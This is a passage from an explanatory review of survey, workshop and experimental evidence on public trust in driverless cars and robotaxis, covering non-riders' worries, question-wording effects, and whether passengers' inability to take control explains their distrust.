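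Much of that coverage appeared between YouGov's last two polls. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began investigating Waymo over the school buses, and one of the company's cars hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. Enthusiasm was nevertheless seven points higher in May than in September. The incidents may have had no effect on the public as a whole, or they may have kept enthusiasm from rising further.

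A before-and-after poll can't separate those possibilities, because anything else that happened between the two dates could also have changed opinion. To attribute the change to a crash, researchers would need polls taken shortly before and after it, with the same wording and sampling, and ideally a comparison group who had not heard about it. Occasionally a crash happens partway through a survey, and researchers can compare people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after. Annual surveys like AAA's are poorly suited to this because a reaction that faded within a few months could begin and end between two surveys.

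Experiments can show what changes people's trust, but so far they have provided little evidence of how long the change lasts. In Avetisian and colleagues' experiment, people who watched the crash video trusted the car far less than the comparison group did, but the researchers did not measure whether the gap remained a month later. The duration matters because someone who reads about a crash in March may not have a chance to ride until June.

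### Do the surveys agree?

Most studies found that trust did not grow in the years up to 2025. *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* (James) compares Americans' answers to the same Gallup questions in 2018 and October 2025. In both years, 19% said they would own or lease a driverless car. The share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% to 19%, even as the share who expected the cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%.

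The decline in fear that AAA recorded after 2023 may be consistent with the falling trust in the Foundation's study. AAA's recent figures compare one year with the next, while the Foundation estimated a trend across seven years, so fear could ease for two years within a longer period of declining trust. The two organisations also asked about different things. A driver may be less afraid of riding in a driverless car and still doubt that it would avoid a crash.

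The evidence for 2026 conflicts more directly. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that an index of comfort with fully automated vehicles was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and April 2026, a month before YouGov found greater enthusiasm. The company, which sells this research to the car industry, surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners. Of these, 58% could correctly identify full automation, up from 43% in 2024, so better understanding had not brought more confidence.

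The disagreement may come partly from the breadth of JD Power's index, which combines seven topics, including buying a self-driving car, using automated public transport and sharing the road with automated vehicles. Growing enthusiasm for robotaxis might barely affect the score, especially among people who already own a car. The index is also consistent with the flat answers to YouGov's question about wanting to ride, which suggests that tolerance of the cars grew more than eagerness to ride in them in 2026.

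By contrast, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026), which uses its daily tracking of company brands, found that Americans' general impression of Waymo declined during 2026 while their willingness to consider using it grew. This covers only one company, and people may dislike a firm while finding its service useful. The rise in enthusiasm for driverless cars in general still rests on a single poll, and would be much more convincing if YouGov's next poll also found it.

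## What are non-riders worried about?

Non-riders worry most that a driverless car will break down or meet a situation it can't handle, with nobody on board to help. Many also object to the cars' possible effect on drivers' jobs, but the share who say so ranges from 1% to 59% depending on how the question is asked. Surveys show roughly how common each worry is, but interviews and group discussions give a better idea of what people mean by it.

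### Worries chosen from a list

In May 2026, YouGov asked Americans to select every disadvantage they saw in riding in a driverless taxi compared with one driven by a human. The most common answers were technical malfunctions and job losses for human drivers, at 59% each. Next came difficulty handling unexpected situations (53%), lack of human assistance (49%), confusion over liability after an accident (40%) and limited ability to adjust the route (36%). Only 15% selected less privacy, and 13% selected overly cautious driving. These figures include the 4% of respondents who had already ridden in a driverless car, but they could have moved any figure by only two or three points.

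A month later, Londoners answered a similar question in the GLA poll, choosing up to three main concerns. They most often chose the vehicle's ability to respond to unexpected situations (48%), the risk of collisions (41%) and system failure (39%). The absence of a human driver and the newness of the technology were each chosen by 28%, and job losses came sixth at 25%. Women were more likely than men to choose collisions, and disabled Londoners were more likely than others to choose unexpected situations.

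The limit of three choices probably explains part of the difference over jobs. The percentages add up to about 3.6 disadvantages per American and about 2.5 per Londoner. A Londoner with five worries had to leave out two, and someone worried about crashes might well leave out taxi drivers' jobs first. Nationality is a less convincing explanation, since Jervis reported that job losses were Britons' greatest fear in YouGov's November poll.

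Limiting how many concerns people can choose can also hide a worry that most of them share. Only 7% of Londoners chose privacy as a main concern, yet in the same poll 73% had little or no trust in the companies to collect and analyse their personal data. A person can distrust a company with their data and still worry more about a collision.

The answers also depend on how a list divides up the subject. Someone who thinks the cars are dangerous could have ticked any of four items on the London list: collisions, system failure, unexpected situations or untested technology. The American list had no item for collisions, so some people who feared one may have ticked malfunctions instead. Neither list included harassment by a stranger or profits going to technology companies as a drawback. Londoners could answer "other" and only 1% did, but people rarely use that option, so the low figure is poor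 evidence that the list was complete.

People may also tick a worry that only occurred to them when they read it. The same feature can put some people off and attract others. When YouGov listed disadvantages and advantages, 27% ticked "no social interaction" as a disadvantage and 34% ticked it as an advantage.

### Worries in people's own words

An open question avoids some of these problems because respondents have to name the worry themselves. For *Driverless Futures* (2022), Tennant, Stares and colleagues asked 4,860 people in the UK at the end of 2021 what first came to mind on hearing the term "self-driving vehicles". Replies could be up to 250 characters long, and the researchers sorted them by topic and tone. The respondents came from online panels, with quotas for age and gender. Britain had no driverless taxi service at the time, so nearly all of them must have been non-riders.

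Safety came up in 54% of the replies, reliability or trust in 15%, control (including who would be responsible) in 8%, and job losses in 1%. These figures include favourable mentions, but few mentions of safety were favourable. About 34% of respondents judged the vehicles unsafe and 4% judged them safe. An overlapping group expressed a feeling more than a judgement, using words such as "terrifying" or "scary".

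The table compares the three surveys. A dash means that the survey had no matching item or category.

| Worry | YouGov, US, 2026 (tick all that apply) | GLA, London, 2026 (choose up to three) | Tennant and colleagues, UK, 2021 (first thing that comes to mind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure or unreliability | 59% | 39% | 11% |
| Unexpected situations | 53% | 48% | – |
| Collisions, or safety in general | – | 41% | 54% |
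| No human driver or human help | 49% | 28% | – |
| Job losses | 59% | 25% | 1% |
| Unclear liability | 40% | – | Part of "control" (8%) |
| Privacy | 15% | 7% | – |
| Cost | – | 12% | 1% |

Replies to the open question, which averaged 13 words, show what people thought of first, while the lists show what they agreed with once reminded of it, so none of the three figures for job losses is the "true" one. Tennant and colleagues warn against treating a topic as unimportant because a reply left it out. Job losses are most likely a widely shared objection that few people think of first. Danger does come to mind first, but the survey had just asked about road rules and transport priorities, which may have made some people think of safety.

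Even with open questions, people's answers depend on what they are asked. When respondents explained later in the survey why the technology should or should not be developed, the share expressing fear fell from 12% to 3%, while the share discussing whether the vehicles would be useful rose from 11% to 30%. Of those whose first reaction had been negative, 38% now gave neutral or positive reasons, so a frightened first reaction is not always a settled objection.

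### Trust that depends on the situation

Pollsters usually ask whether people would trust a driverless car, but in interviews many people say it depends on what the car has to deal with. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*, interviewed 41 licensed drivers who had just watched an automated car lap a racetrack in a simulator. The study was mainly about whether the car could teach them to race. Nearly all the drivers said a lack of trust made them reluctant to use automated vehicles, and their most common doubt was whether the vehicles would be safe and reliable.

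Some interviewees worried only about rare or extreme circumstances, while others had little confidence in the car wherever it might meet a pedestrian, an animal or another driver, which covers most ordinary streets. Both groups could truthfully tell a pollster that they were uncomfortable, though the first might be more willing to take a trip across town. The researchers selected people for their inexperience at racing, so a few may already have ridden in a driverless car.

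British public dialogues show in more detail the situations people have in mind. In a public dialogue, organisers bring the same people together several times, give them information, let them question specialists and record their discussions. The Department for Transport's *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023) describes one held in 2022 in rural Alnwick, the town of Taunton and the city of Manchester. It involved 177 members of the public and 64 people from groups the department particularly wanted to hear from, such as older and disabled people. They discussed the drawbacks in the first workshop, after watching three introductory videos but before riding in trial vehicles.

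In discussion, participants gave specific examples of "unexpected situations". They wondered whether a car could tell a plastic bag from a child, and what it would do on black ice. Rural participants imagined it stuck behind sheep. Others imagined stand-offs at junctions because the car wouldn't understand a driver waving it through. Some were more willing to use a self-driving vehicle for a regular commute than for a trip somewhere new, because they thought it would have fewer decisions to make on a familiar route.

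People who took part in an earlier government dialogue had much the same worries. *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019) reports on 158 people who attended workshops in five places in late 2018. When they voted on their main concerns, they consistently put equipment failure and failure to react to unexpected situations near the top, with hacking third. Londoners put two very similar items in their top three in 2026, so these worries have persisted through nearly eight years of technical progress.

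Some worries may come partly from the research itself. The 2018 participants feared that a lost internet connection would leave vehicles stranded or unsafe. McCool thinks the phrase "connected and automated vehicles", which described the subject of the dialogue, led them to assume that the vehicles needed a constant connection, and the organisers neither confirmed nor corrected the assumption. The participants also sounded more negative in discussion than in their votes, perhaps because they felt more strongly about voicing concerns than approval. What people say in a workshop can therefore make them seem more worried than they are.

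### Who would help?

The 49% of Americans who ticked "lack of human assistance" could have meant many kinds of help, from carrying luggage to calling an ambulance. Siegfried, Bayne and colleagues (2021), in *Older Adult Willingness to Use Fully Autonomous Vehicle (FAV) Ride Sharing*, give examples from people likely to need that help. In 2019 they asked 124 Americans aged 65 to 99 what would make them willing to use a driverless ride service, 68 in telephone interviews and 56 in ten focus groups.

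Of the 124 people, 73 (58.9%) were unwilling to ride, 26 (21%) were willing, and the rest were unsure or gave no answer. Nearly half of the unwilling group gave safety or the technology as a reason. Several distrusted computers in general, and five mentioned crashes they had heard about. When asked what would change their minds, far more people named a proven safety record than being able to override the car.

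Thirteen people said they would rather have a driver, and most of them already used ride services. Some of their reasons had nothing to do with how well the car would drive. Three enjoyed the conversation, and two wanted somebody there in case of a medical problem, or to help them out of the car because of poor sight. Even a car that never crashed would not meet these needs. Robotaxi companies offer a support line, but a remote agent can't physically help a passenger out of the car.

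The 58.9% describes the study's 124 participants, not older Americans in general. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points, and this one was not random. The researchers recruited through ride services and a recruitment firm, and the participants were nearly all white and mostly women. People who use ride services might be unusually open to a new kind of taxi or unusually attached to their drivers, so the direction of the bias is unclear. YouGov's 2026 finding that 76% of Americans aged 65 and over would not want to ride is a better guide to how common reluctance is in this age group, though its respondents were also volunteers.

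Small studies like this one can show that a worry exists and how people reason about it, but not how common it is. They can easily miss a worry altogether. If one person in twenty holds it, the chance that a random sample of 16 people includes none of them is 0.95^16, or about 44%. In a focus group, people may also stay quiet about a worry they share once someone else has raised it. The 13 people who asked for a driver are therefore a minimum count of those who wanted one, and the other 111 were not necessarily happy without one.

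The small study by Ma and colleagues is useful because most national polls include too few blind and low-vision people to analyse separately. Its 16 participants talked in groups of two or three before, during and after the simulated ride. They said their initial trust was high because they already trust their lives to drivers they cannot see every day, and one said an unseen driver "might as well be driverless".

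Their worries centred on the start and end of the trip. They might not find a parked electric car because it is silent, and one man complained that when a car honks to identify itself, the honking stops before he can locate the sound. A door that opens automatically could hit someone who expects it to be closed. They also worried about getting out beside a pole, not knowing exactly where the car had stopped, and finding the doors locked after a crash.

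During the ride, they worried less about mechanical failure than about how the vehicle drove. When it braked hard, they wanted to know why, which a sighted companion would normally tell them. Ma and colleagues suggest that an unexplained jolt could damage trust more in a driverless car than in an ordinary taxi, because the passenger may blame driverless cars as a whole rather than one driver. When these participants spoke of control, they mostly meant having a say in the route.

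Participants in the 2018 dialogue first saw disabled people as the main beneficiaries of self-driving vehicles, because those who cannot drive could travel alone. On reflection, they also saw drawbacks to travelling alone. They asked who would help such passengers in and out, and what would happen if somebody fell ill on the way.

### Personal security without a driver

Passengers may also want a driver on board because they worry about how other people will behave. In the Department for Transport's 2022 dialogue, participants feared that vehicles without staff would attract theft, drug dealing and antisocial behaviour, with no neutral person on board to step in. Women and people who travelled at night raised this especially often.

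According to McCool, participants in the 2018 dialogue said they would feel safer in a vehicle with at least eight people in it, where they could move away from someone threatening, or in one where they knew the other passengers. They disagreed about whether it was safer to get off at home or at a central stop. Getting off at home means a shorter walk but also shows a stranger where you live. Women and people travelling with children were the least willing to share.

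Most of this concerns shared shuttles and pods, so it applies only partly to robotaxis, which generally carry one person or a group travelling together. Removing the driver also removes a possible threat, and in the American poll 29% ticked "less risk of harm from a human driver" as an advantage of driverless taxis. A woman who avoids night buses might feel safer in a robotaxi than with a driver she doesn't know, but that might change if the car stopped somewhere she didn't want to be. None of the surveys in the table counted fear of other people as a drawback, so they don't show how many non-riders feel it.

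### Doubts about the companies

Some non-riders doubt the companies as much as the cars. The clearest recent evidence is in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), which reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately to discuss the British legal requirement that automated vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

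Most participants thought this standard was reasonable, at least once they understood that it meant better than average driving. Several doubted that companies would keep to it. One driver in Leicester expected firms to put all their effort into an impressive launch and then let standards slip over the years. Participants said they distrusted safety information directly from manufacturers. Non-drivers in Leicester explained that companies stand to make money by putting the vehicles on the road quickly. The groups generally preferred evidence from an independent body.

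Concern about inadequate testing had come up before. Some drivers Kaufman and colleagues interviewed in the United States distrusted the companies and feared they would put under-tested software on the road. In the 2018 British dialogue, many people worried that firms racing to develop the technology would cut testing short, and some were surprised to learn that trials had already begun on public roads. One participant accepted that the industry would learn from accidents but did not want their own family to be the victims.

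The survey by Tennant and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common these doubts were in 2021. Forty per cent of respondents agreed that they did not trust the companies to make sure the vehicles were safe, and 25% disagreed. More than seven in ten thought the companies would benefit most from the technology. Yet about half had "medium" or "high" confidence in the companies' decisions about introducing it, while 57% had little or no confidence in national governments to regulate its introduction. Much of the distrust was therefore directed at the authorities. People in the 2026 workshops, by contrast, wanted government to set the standard, but someone can doubt that a regulator will do the job well and still prefer it to a company checking its own work.

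Some people distrust the machines as well as the companies. Several of the older Americans distrusted computers no matter who made them. The two kinds of distrust are hard to separate in practice, because passengers know the software only through what others tell them, and a person who doubts the company has little reason to be reassured by its safety figures.

People also worry about who would be held responsible for a crash. Participants in the 2022 dialogue often asked about this, and one wanted to know whether a passenger who had been asleep would take the blame. Some feared long legal disputes that would leave victims without justice. In the American poll, 40% saw confusion over liability as a disadvantage, but the results don't show how many were thinking of compensation for an injury and how many feared being held responsible themselves.

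### Objections to the effects on jobs and streets

Surveys that ask only about riding miss objections to what the cars might do to a city. In *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions*, Stilgoe argued that researchers had mostly treated the public as potential consumers of self-driving cars, whereas the 2018 dialogue, which Stilgoe worked on, treated them as citizens. Citizens have to live with the cars' effects even if they choose not to use them.

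Job losses are the most familiar of these effects. In YouGov's list of disadvantages of riding in a driverless taxi, 59% ticked job losses, although these affect drivers rather than passengers. When YouGov asked separately about effects on society, only 43% expected driverless cars to be bad for the job market. Some people may expect drivers to lose work but other people to gain it, or may have ticked job losses only because the item was on the list. YouGov did not ask in either question whether people would refuse a ride for the drivers' sake.

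Participants in the 2022 dialogue imagined mass redundancies among bus, train and taxi drivers. When the organisers pressed them, they accepted that the technology would create some jobs, but fewer than it would destroy. Putting an attendant on each vehicle might have eased worries about employment and security, but some participants saw little point in replacing a driver with a self-driving vehicle and an attendant.

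Half of the respondents in the American poll thought driverless cars would be bad for people's driving skill, which was the most common negative expectation. Opinion was more evenly divided on congestion, where 25% expected a positive effect and 28% a negative one. More people expected the environment to benefit (26%) than to suffer (18%).

In the same poll, 62% said they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, nearly the same share as would feel unsafe as a passenger in one (61%). Only 26% would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city without them. Refusing to ride doesn't ease a pedestrian's worry, which may help explain why people who never intend to use the cars still have strong views about allowing them.

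British attitudes in 2021 were similar. Tennant and colleagues found that 55% would be uncomfortable using the roads alongside self-driving vehicles, compared with 58% who would be uncomfortable riding in one. Forty-three per cent thought that self-driving and human-driven vehicles should not share the same stretch of road. Only some respondents answered the questions about pedestrians. Of these, 41% agreed that self-driving vehicles would be dangerous for pedestrians, but 39% agreed that they would be safer for pedestrians than human drivers are.

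Other objections are about fairness and public money. Participants in the 2022 dialogue expected private self-driving cars to go to the wealthy, and some in Manchester thought it would be cheaper to improve the transport they already had. One person in Alnwick pointed out that delivery drivers help older customers bring their shopping in, a service that would be lost with a delivery robot.

Only 8% of these participants began the dialogue believing that self-driving vehicles had more disadvantages than advantages, compared with 34% in a Department for Transport national survey of 4,027 people. Because even this favourable group objected so much, the objections can't merely be excuses from people already opposed to the vehicles.

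Some non-riders may not be afraid of driverless vehicles but see no need for the service. Of seven possible uses that Tennant and colleagues described to British respondents, only buses and small delivery pods were rated useful to society by a majority. More respondents rated self-driving taxis not useful than useful, and better safety figures alone would not give those who rated them not useful a reason to book one.

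## How much does it matter that the passenger cannot take over?

Being unable to take over probably explains only a modest part of people's distrust of driverless cars. Taxi passengers can't take over from a human driver either, yet most Americans would feel safe with a person at the wheel and unsafe without one. But control matters a great deal to some people, and some evidence suggests that having a small say in what the car does makes a ride less worrying.

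One explanation for distrust of driverless cars is that nobody on board can take over the steering or braking. If that were most of the problem, working pedals would remove most of the distrust, and people would be nearly as wary of any vehicle that somebody else drives. A broader explanation is that people lack perceived control, the sense that they could affect what the car does, if only by asking it to slow down. This explanation is harder to test, because a passenger may feel some control over a human driver just by being able to talk to them.

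### Evidence that people want to keep the controls

In a 2015 survey by Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan, about 96% of roughly 500 licensed US drivers wanted completely self-driving vehicles to have a steering wheel and pedals, or some other controls. The question attached no price to keeping the controls, which made it easy to say yes. Most respondents were also probably picturing a car of their own, since hardly anyone could hail a robotaxi in 2015. People who want a steering wheel in their own car may still be willing to ride in a taxi without one.

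Drivers also favour levels of automation that leave them a role. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety asked which level they would feel safest having in a car they used regularly. Levels 2 and 3 came out highest and Level 5 lowest. That fits the control hypothesis, but it also fits doubt about the software, because software that does less of the driving has fewer chances to make a mistake. Familiarity could also explain the result, since many drivers have used Level 2 systems and hardly any have used Level 5.

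Answers about "control" can be hard to interpret. In the Foundation's 2025 survey, 32.6% of drivers were extremely or very concerned about a lack of driving control at Level 2, even though the driver is in control the whole time at that level. More were concerned about malfunction (47.2%), price (46.8%) or relying too much on the technology (44.0%). Malfunction was the most common concern at every level. At Level 5 it reached 80.6%, higher than either item about no longer being able to drive.

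The wording in GB News' *Motorists back away from self-driving cars* is also ambiguous. Some of the British motorists it describes were most concerned about "the lack of human control", while 12% picked hacking and 11% picked insurance and liability. "Human control" could mean control by the respondent or by any human. Passengers in an ordinary taxi have given up their own control, but a human is still driving.

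The Consumer Intelligence survey of UK drivers gives a clearer sign that people are attached to their own driving. Huseyin reports that 73% would trust their own judgement more than the car's systems, but only 54% said they would not use a fully self-driving car. So at least 19% of the sample trusted themselves more and still did not rule out using one.

Some of this confidence is misplaced. In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson asked students to compare their driving with that of others in the study, and 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes put themselves in the safer half. Being in control seems to strengthen this belief. Frank McKenna found in 1993 that people thought they were less likely than average to have an accident as drivers, but not as passengers. Drivers who overestimate their skill will also overestimate what they could do by taking over.

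Research on voluntary risk offers another reason why control might matter, though it doesn't fit driverless cars especially well. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the dangers of various activities and technologies, and estimated that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from things they choose to do, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them. Paul Slovic and other psychologists later argued that much of the difference comes from other qualities of the risks, such as how much people dread them. Starr's theory also implies that driverless cars should trouble pedestrians, who have no say, more than passengers, who choose to get in, but almost equal shares of Americans told YouGov that they would feel unsafe in each role.

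### How a small say changes the use of an algorithm

The best-known experiments on control and automation involve forecasting rather than vehicles. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied why people reject formulas that forecast better than humans do. In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, and more accurate forecasts earned them a larger share of a $5 bonus.

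Participants could get help from a statistical model. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the model drew on data from thousands of students and that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. They then assigned each person to one of four conditions:

- Some had to choose between the model's forecasts exactly as they stood and their own forecasts.
- Some faced the same choice but could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.
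- Some could overrule the model completely, but for only 10 of the 20 students.
- The rest saw every forecast and used it as much or as little as they liked, so they had no choice to make beforehand.

Only about a third of people chose to use the model's forecasts when they could not change them, compared with roughly three-quarters when they could make either kind of limited adjustment. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference in a follow-up study, which suggests that people wanted some control but cared little about how much. In a third study, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the algorithm and were more likely to choose an algorithm again.

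This is good evidence for the broad form of the hypothesis. Moving a forecast by a few percentiles is closer to asking a robotaxi for another route than to taking the wheel, and it was enough to change what people chose. They also had money at stake, which makes their choices stronger evidence than survey answers.

An experiment on test scores is still limited evidence about traffic. The most anyone could lose was a $5 bonus, and participants had time to think before changing a number, whereas a passenger might have only a second or two to correct a car. Participants were also young, with an average age of 22. They chose between the model and their own judgement, while someone hailing a taxi usually chooses between a human driver and an automated one.

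In a supplementary study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people also preferred to use a nonexpert participant's forecasts when they could modify them. They seem to want a say over any source they expect to make mistakes. If that holds for vehicles, people should also want influence over human drivers, so this desire can't by itself explain why they prefer a human driver to a computer.

"Algorithm aversion" is also a poor label for what most non-riders feel. The term originally meant people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it made fewer than a human did. In the 2015 experiments that introduced the term, most people who knew nothing about the algorithm's performance were willing to rely on it. Non-riders haven't experienced a robotaxi's driving directly, but many have read about its errors, which may affect them in much the same way as seeing the errors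 would.

People also do not reject algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They pointed to how readily people already rely on search engines, spell-checkers and film recommendations. Neither these tools nor the algorithms in the study could injure anyone. The preference for algorithmic advice also weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate, which fits drivers' confidence in themselves.

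### Passengers cannot override a human driver either

The simplest test of the narrow hypothesis is to compare a driverless car with one that somebody else drives. YouGov asked several such questions in its May 2026 poll of Americans. In the table, the rows for "safer" questions show the share who chose each car, and the last row shows the share who would feel very or somewhat safe.

| Question | Human-driven car | Driverless car | Would the respondent control the human-driven car? |
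|---|---|---|---|
| Safer to ride in now, if you drive the other car | 72% | 8% | Yes |
| Safer to ride in now, if an average person drives the other car | 65% | 7% | No |
| Safer to ride in 50 years from now, if an average person drives the other car | 34% | 30% | No |
| Safer to encounter at a crosswalk now | 61% | 11% | No |
| Would feel safe as a passenger | 81% | 29% | No |

The human driver's lead shrinks only from 64 points to 58 when the driver is somebody else instead of the respondent. If distrust came mainly from not being at the wheel, the lead should have shrunk much more. The share choosing the human driver falls from 72% to 65%, a larger drop than chance would usually produce in a poll this size, so faith in one's own driving, or the wish to be in control, does seem to have some effect. That effect may be slightly larger than the figures suggest, because the sample included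 people who don't drive, who had little reason to pick a car with themselves at the wheel.

As passengers, 81% of respondents would feel safe in a car driven by a person and 29% in a driverless one, though they couldn't override either. Most probably imagined a friend or relative driving, who would seem safer than a typical taxi driver.

When YouGov asked 1,002 US adults to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver, at the same price and convenience, 78% chose the human driver. In YouGov's British poll, 85% did. Passengers can't take over the driving in either taxi, so their inability to do so can't explain the preference.

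People's expectations for the distant future also count against the narrow hypothesis. When asked which car would be safer to ride in 50 years from now, respondents put the human driver ahead by only four points, and 26% were not sure. People have nothing at stake when they make predictions about the 2070s, but the human driver's lead nearly disappears even though the question did not mention any new controls for passengers. The lead presumably shrinks because respondents expect the technology to improve.

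Driving one's own car doesn't remove the unease either. In the same poll, 69% would feel safe driving in a city without driverless cars, but only 31% would in a city with them. They would be in control of their own car in both cities, so their worry must be about what the other cars might do.

### What a human driver provides besides driving

Passengers can feel safe with a human driver even though they cannot take over, so people do not need an override to feel safe. Being unable to take over could still matter in a driverless vehicle, because a human driver provides several things that passengers lack when the driver's seat is empty.

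Taxi passengers have a form of control even though they never touch a pedal. They can tell the driver to slow down, point out a cyclist or ask to get out at the next corner, and most drivers will comply. People who say they would feel safe with a human driver may be counting on this influence.

A human driver also shares the danger. A taxi driver who runs a red light may be hurt along with the passenger and can lose a licence or a livelihood over it, while neither risk applies to software. Some passengers may trust a driver's judgement, whatever they think of the driver's skill, because the driver has the same reason to be careful as they do.

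A driver's company may also matter. The Harris Poll's *UK consumers don’t fully trust driverless taxis but would still use them* found that concern about losing human interaction was especially high among older adults, women and people outside cities. However, 37% of respondents saw fewer awkward or unwanted interactions with drivers as a benefit.

Familiarity is perhaps the hardest of these to set aside. Almost everyone has been driven by other people since childhood and has arrived safely nearly every time, but most respondents have never taken a driverless ride and can only guess what it would be like. The poll can show that something other than the override matters a great deal, but not how many of the 52 points are due to conversation, shared danger, familiarity or doubts about the software.

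A small Korean study suggests that passengers trust some human drivers more than others, even when they cannot take over from any of them. In *A Study on Anxiety about Using Robo-taxis* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020), 28 participants rated how anxious they felt in other vehicles on a seven-point scale before taking a simulated robotaxi ride in Seoul. They averaged 3.04 for cars that other people drive and 3.64 for ordinary taxis, with no override in either. Knowing the driver may explain the difference, but with so few participants it could also be chance.

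### Driverless trains and blind passengers

Trains offer another comparison, because passengers have never been able to steer or brake them. In a survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, US drivers were more comfortable with automated subways and trains than with any other kind of automated transport covered. Their comfort with automated subways and trains also grew over the years, while their comfort with full automation in the other kinds fell.

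YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable riding self-driving trains and Tubes, but that most were uncomfortable with self-driving cars. Many Londoners have already ridden similar trains on the Docklands Light Railway, which has carried passengers without a driver in a cab since 1987, with a member of staff on board.

These results show that people can accept a vehicle they cannot override. They are weaker evidence that the override doesn't matter in a car, because train passengers don't expect to drive. Someone who has driven for thirty years may notice that they can't take over in a driverless car, even if they would never notice this on the Tube.

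Comparing buses with trains helps answer that objection, because passengers don't expect to drive either one. Yet Americans were less comfortable with automated buses than with automated trains, and the two trends moved in opposite directions. Passengers lack control in both, so that can't explain the difference. The road is a more likely explanation. A train runs on rails, usually on a track closed to other traffic, and doesn't have to share a lane with cyclists. This fits the worry about unexpected situations that non-riders often mention.

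Most blind people are always passengers in cars, so their views come closer to testing how much it matters that a passenger cannot take over. Ma and colleagues studied 16 blind and low-vision passengers. One, who began with high trust, thought sighted people would find it much harder to hand their safety to a driverless car because they were not used to doing so. If that is right, people who drive every day may miss control partly because they are used to having it.

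Participants were used to riding as passengers but still wanted some control. They wanted a say in the route, and a few liked the idea of sitting in the driver's seat, even though they did not expect to drive. Seven of the 16 had driven legally before losing their sight. Not all participants wanted more information, and several found a running commentary stressful or even mocking when they could do nothing about what it described.

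This group is hard to compare fairly with sighted drivers, because people who can't drive stand to gain much more from a driverless car, and that alone could make them more willing to trust one. Comparing sighted people with and without driving licences, matched for age and income and living in the same city, would better show how the habit of control affects trust.

### Real control, felt control and information

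Features such as a stop button or a screen could reassure a passenger in different ways, and experiments need to distinguish them. A passenger has real control if pressing the button makes the car pull over. Felt control is the belief that the button would work, which a passenger can have without pressing it. A screen showing that the car has detected a cyclist provides information but no control, though it may answer the question that made the passenger want control.

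Laboratory experiments from around 1970 show that feeling in control can help even when people don't use that control. David Glass and Jerome Singer had people work during bursts of loud noise. Some participants had a button that would stop the noise, but the experimenters asked them to avoid using it if they could. They generally didn't press it, so they heard the same noise as everyone else, yet afterwards they persisted longer with unsolvable puzzles. A stop button in a robotaxi could plausibly work in the same way for the many passengers who never press it, although irritating noise is different from fear of a crash.

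Yoo and colleagues tested a stop button on real streets. They worked with the carmaker Hyundai, which helped fund the research. Participants sat in the front passenger seat of what they believed was a robotaxi, beside an opaque partition that hid a human driver. The route through central Seoul took about an hour, and riders tapped a phone whenever they felt anxious. Afterwards they watched video of those moments and explained what had bothered them.

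The first 21 riders had only basic displays. Most of their anxious moments came from events outside the car, such as vehicles cutting in, pedestrians stepping out and badly parked cars blocking the way. When interviewers asked about their concerns, 53% of the answers were about unreliable technology, and others were about being unable to control the car or communicate with it. One rider expected to feel anxious without a button that could mechanically stop the vehicle.

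The interviewers also asked what riders would do if the car behaved strangely. In 41% of answers, riders said they would contact the control centre, and in 38% they said they would force the car to stop. During the ride, the researchers had staged a warning about an accident ahead, with one button to stop the car and another to call staff. Every woman who got the warning called or tried to call, while most of the men pressed the stop button. There were too few men to conclude much from the difference between the sexes, but many of these riders clearly wanted to be able to talk to someone at least as much as they wanted to be able to stop the car.

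For the last seven riders, the researchers added an emergency stop, a setting for faster or more cautious driving, and a horn button. They also added a voice assistant, an indicator of which way the car would turn, a view from an outside camera, and a sleep mode with an alarm. Riders rated every feature as at least somewhat helpful against anxiety. The emergency stop and the speed setting scored above five out of seven, but so did the turn indicator and the voice assistant, which mainly provided information. These riders were more satisfied with the service than the first group and more willing to use it again.

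The study can't show whether the stop button contributed to that improvement, because all the features arrived together and the researchers did not assign riders to the two versions at random. The earlier riders had also briefly had a halt button. Fifteen sources of anxiety from the first round did not come up in the second, but a smaller group would miss some of them anyway. A worry that affects one rider in ten has about an 89% chance of appearing among 21 people (1 − 0.9^21) but only a 52% chance among seven (1 − 0.9^7).

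The study is also weak evidence about cars with no staff on board. The researchers told every rider that a technician was on board for emergencies, so all of them believed that somebody could step in. When a passenger presses "Pull over" in a robotaxi, only the automated system can carry out the request, so the passenger might find the button less comforting.

### Does an attendant help?

People say they would be more willing to ride with a member of staff on board. Xiaoxia Dong, Matthew DiScenna and Erick Guerra asked public transport users in Philadelphia about driverless buses in a study published in 2019. Around two-thirds said they would ride if an employee was on board to monitor the bus and help customers, but only about one in eight would ride without one. YouGov also found that Londoners were more comfortable with self-driving trains if a staff member was on board.

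In these cases the passenger has the same control with or without the attendant. The attendant adds another person's control, along with help, company and some protection from other passengers. The Philadelphia employee both monitored the bus and looked after customers, so we can't tell from the result which role people valued. Staff on the Docklands Light Railway can drive the train if necessary, and a Londoner who likes the idea of staff on board may be thinking of that, or of having someone to deal with a drunk passenger.

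Separating these effects would take an experiment that varies what the attendant can do. Some riders might travel with an attendant who can brake, others with one who has no controls, and others alone with a live voice link to staff. If the attendant without controls reassured riders as much as the one who can brake, human presence would matter more than the override. If the voice link worked almost as well, having someone to talk to would matter more than having someone in the vehicle.

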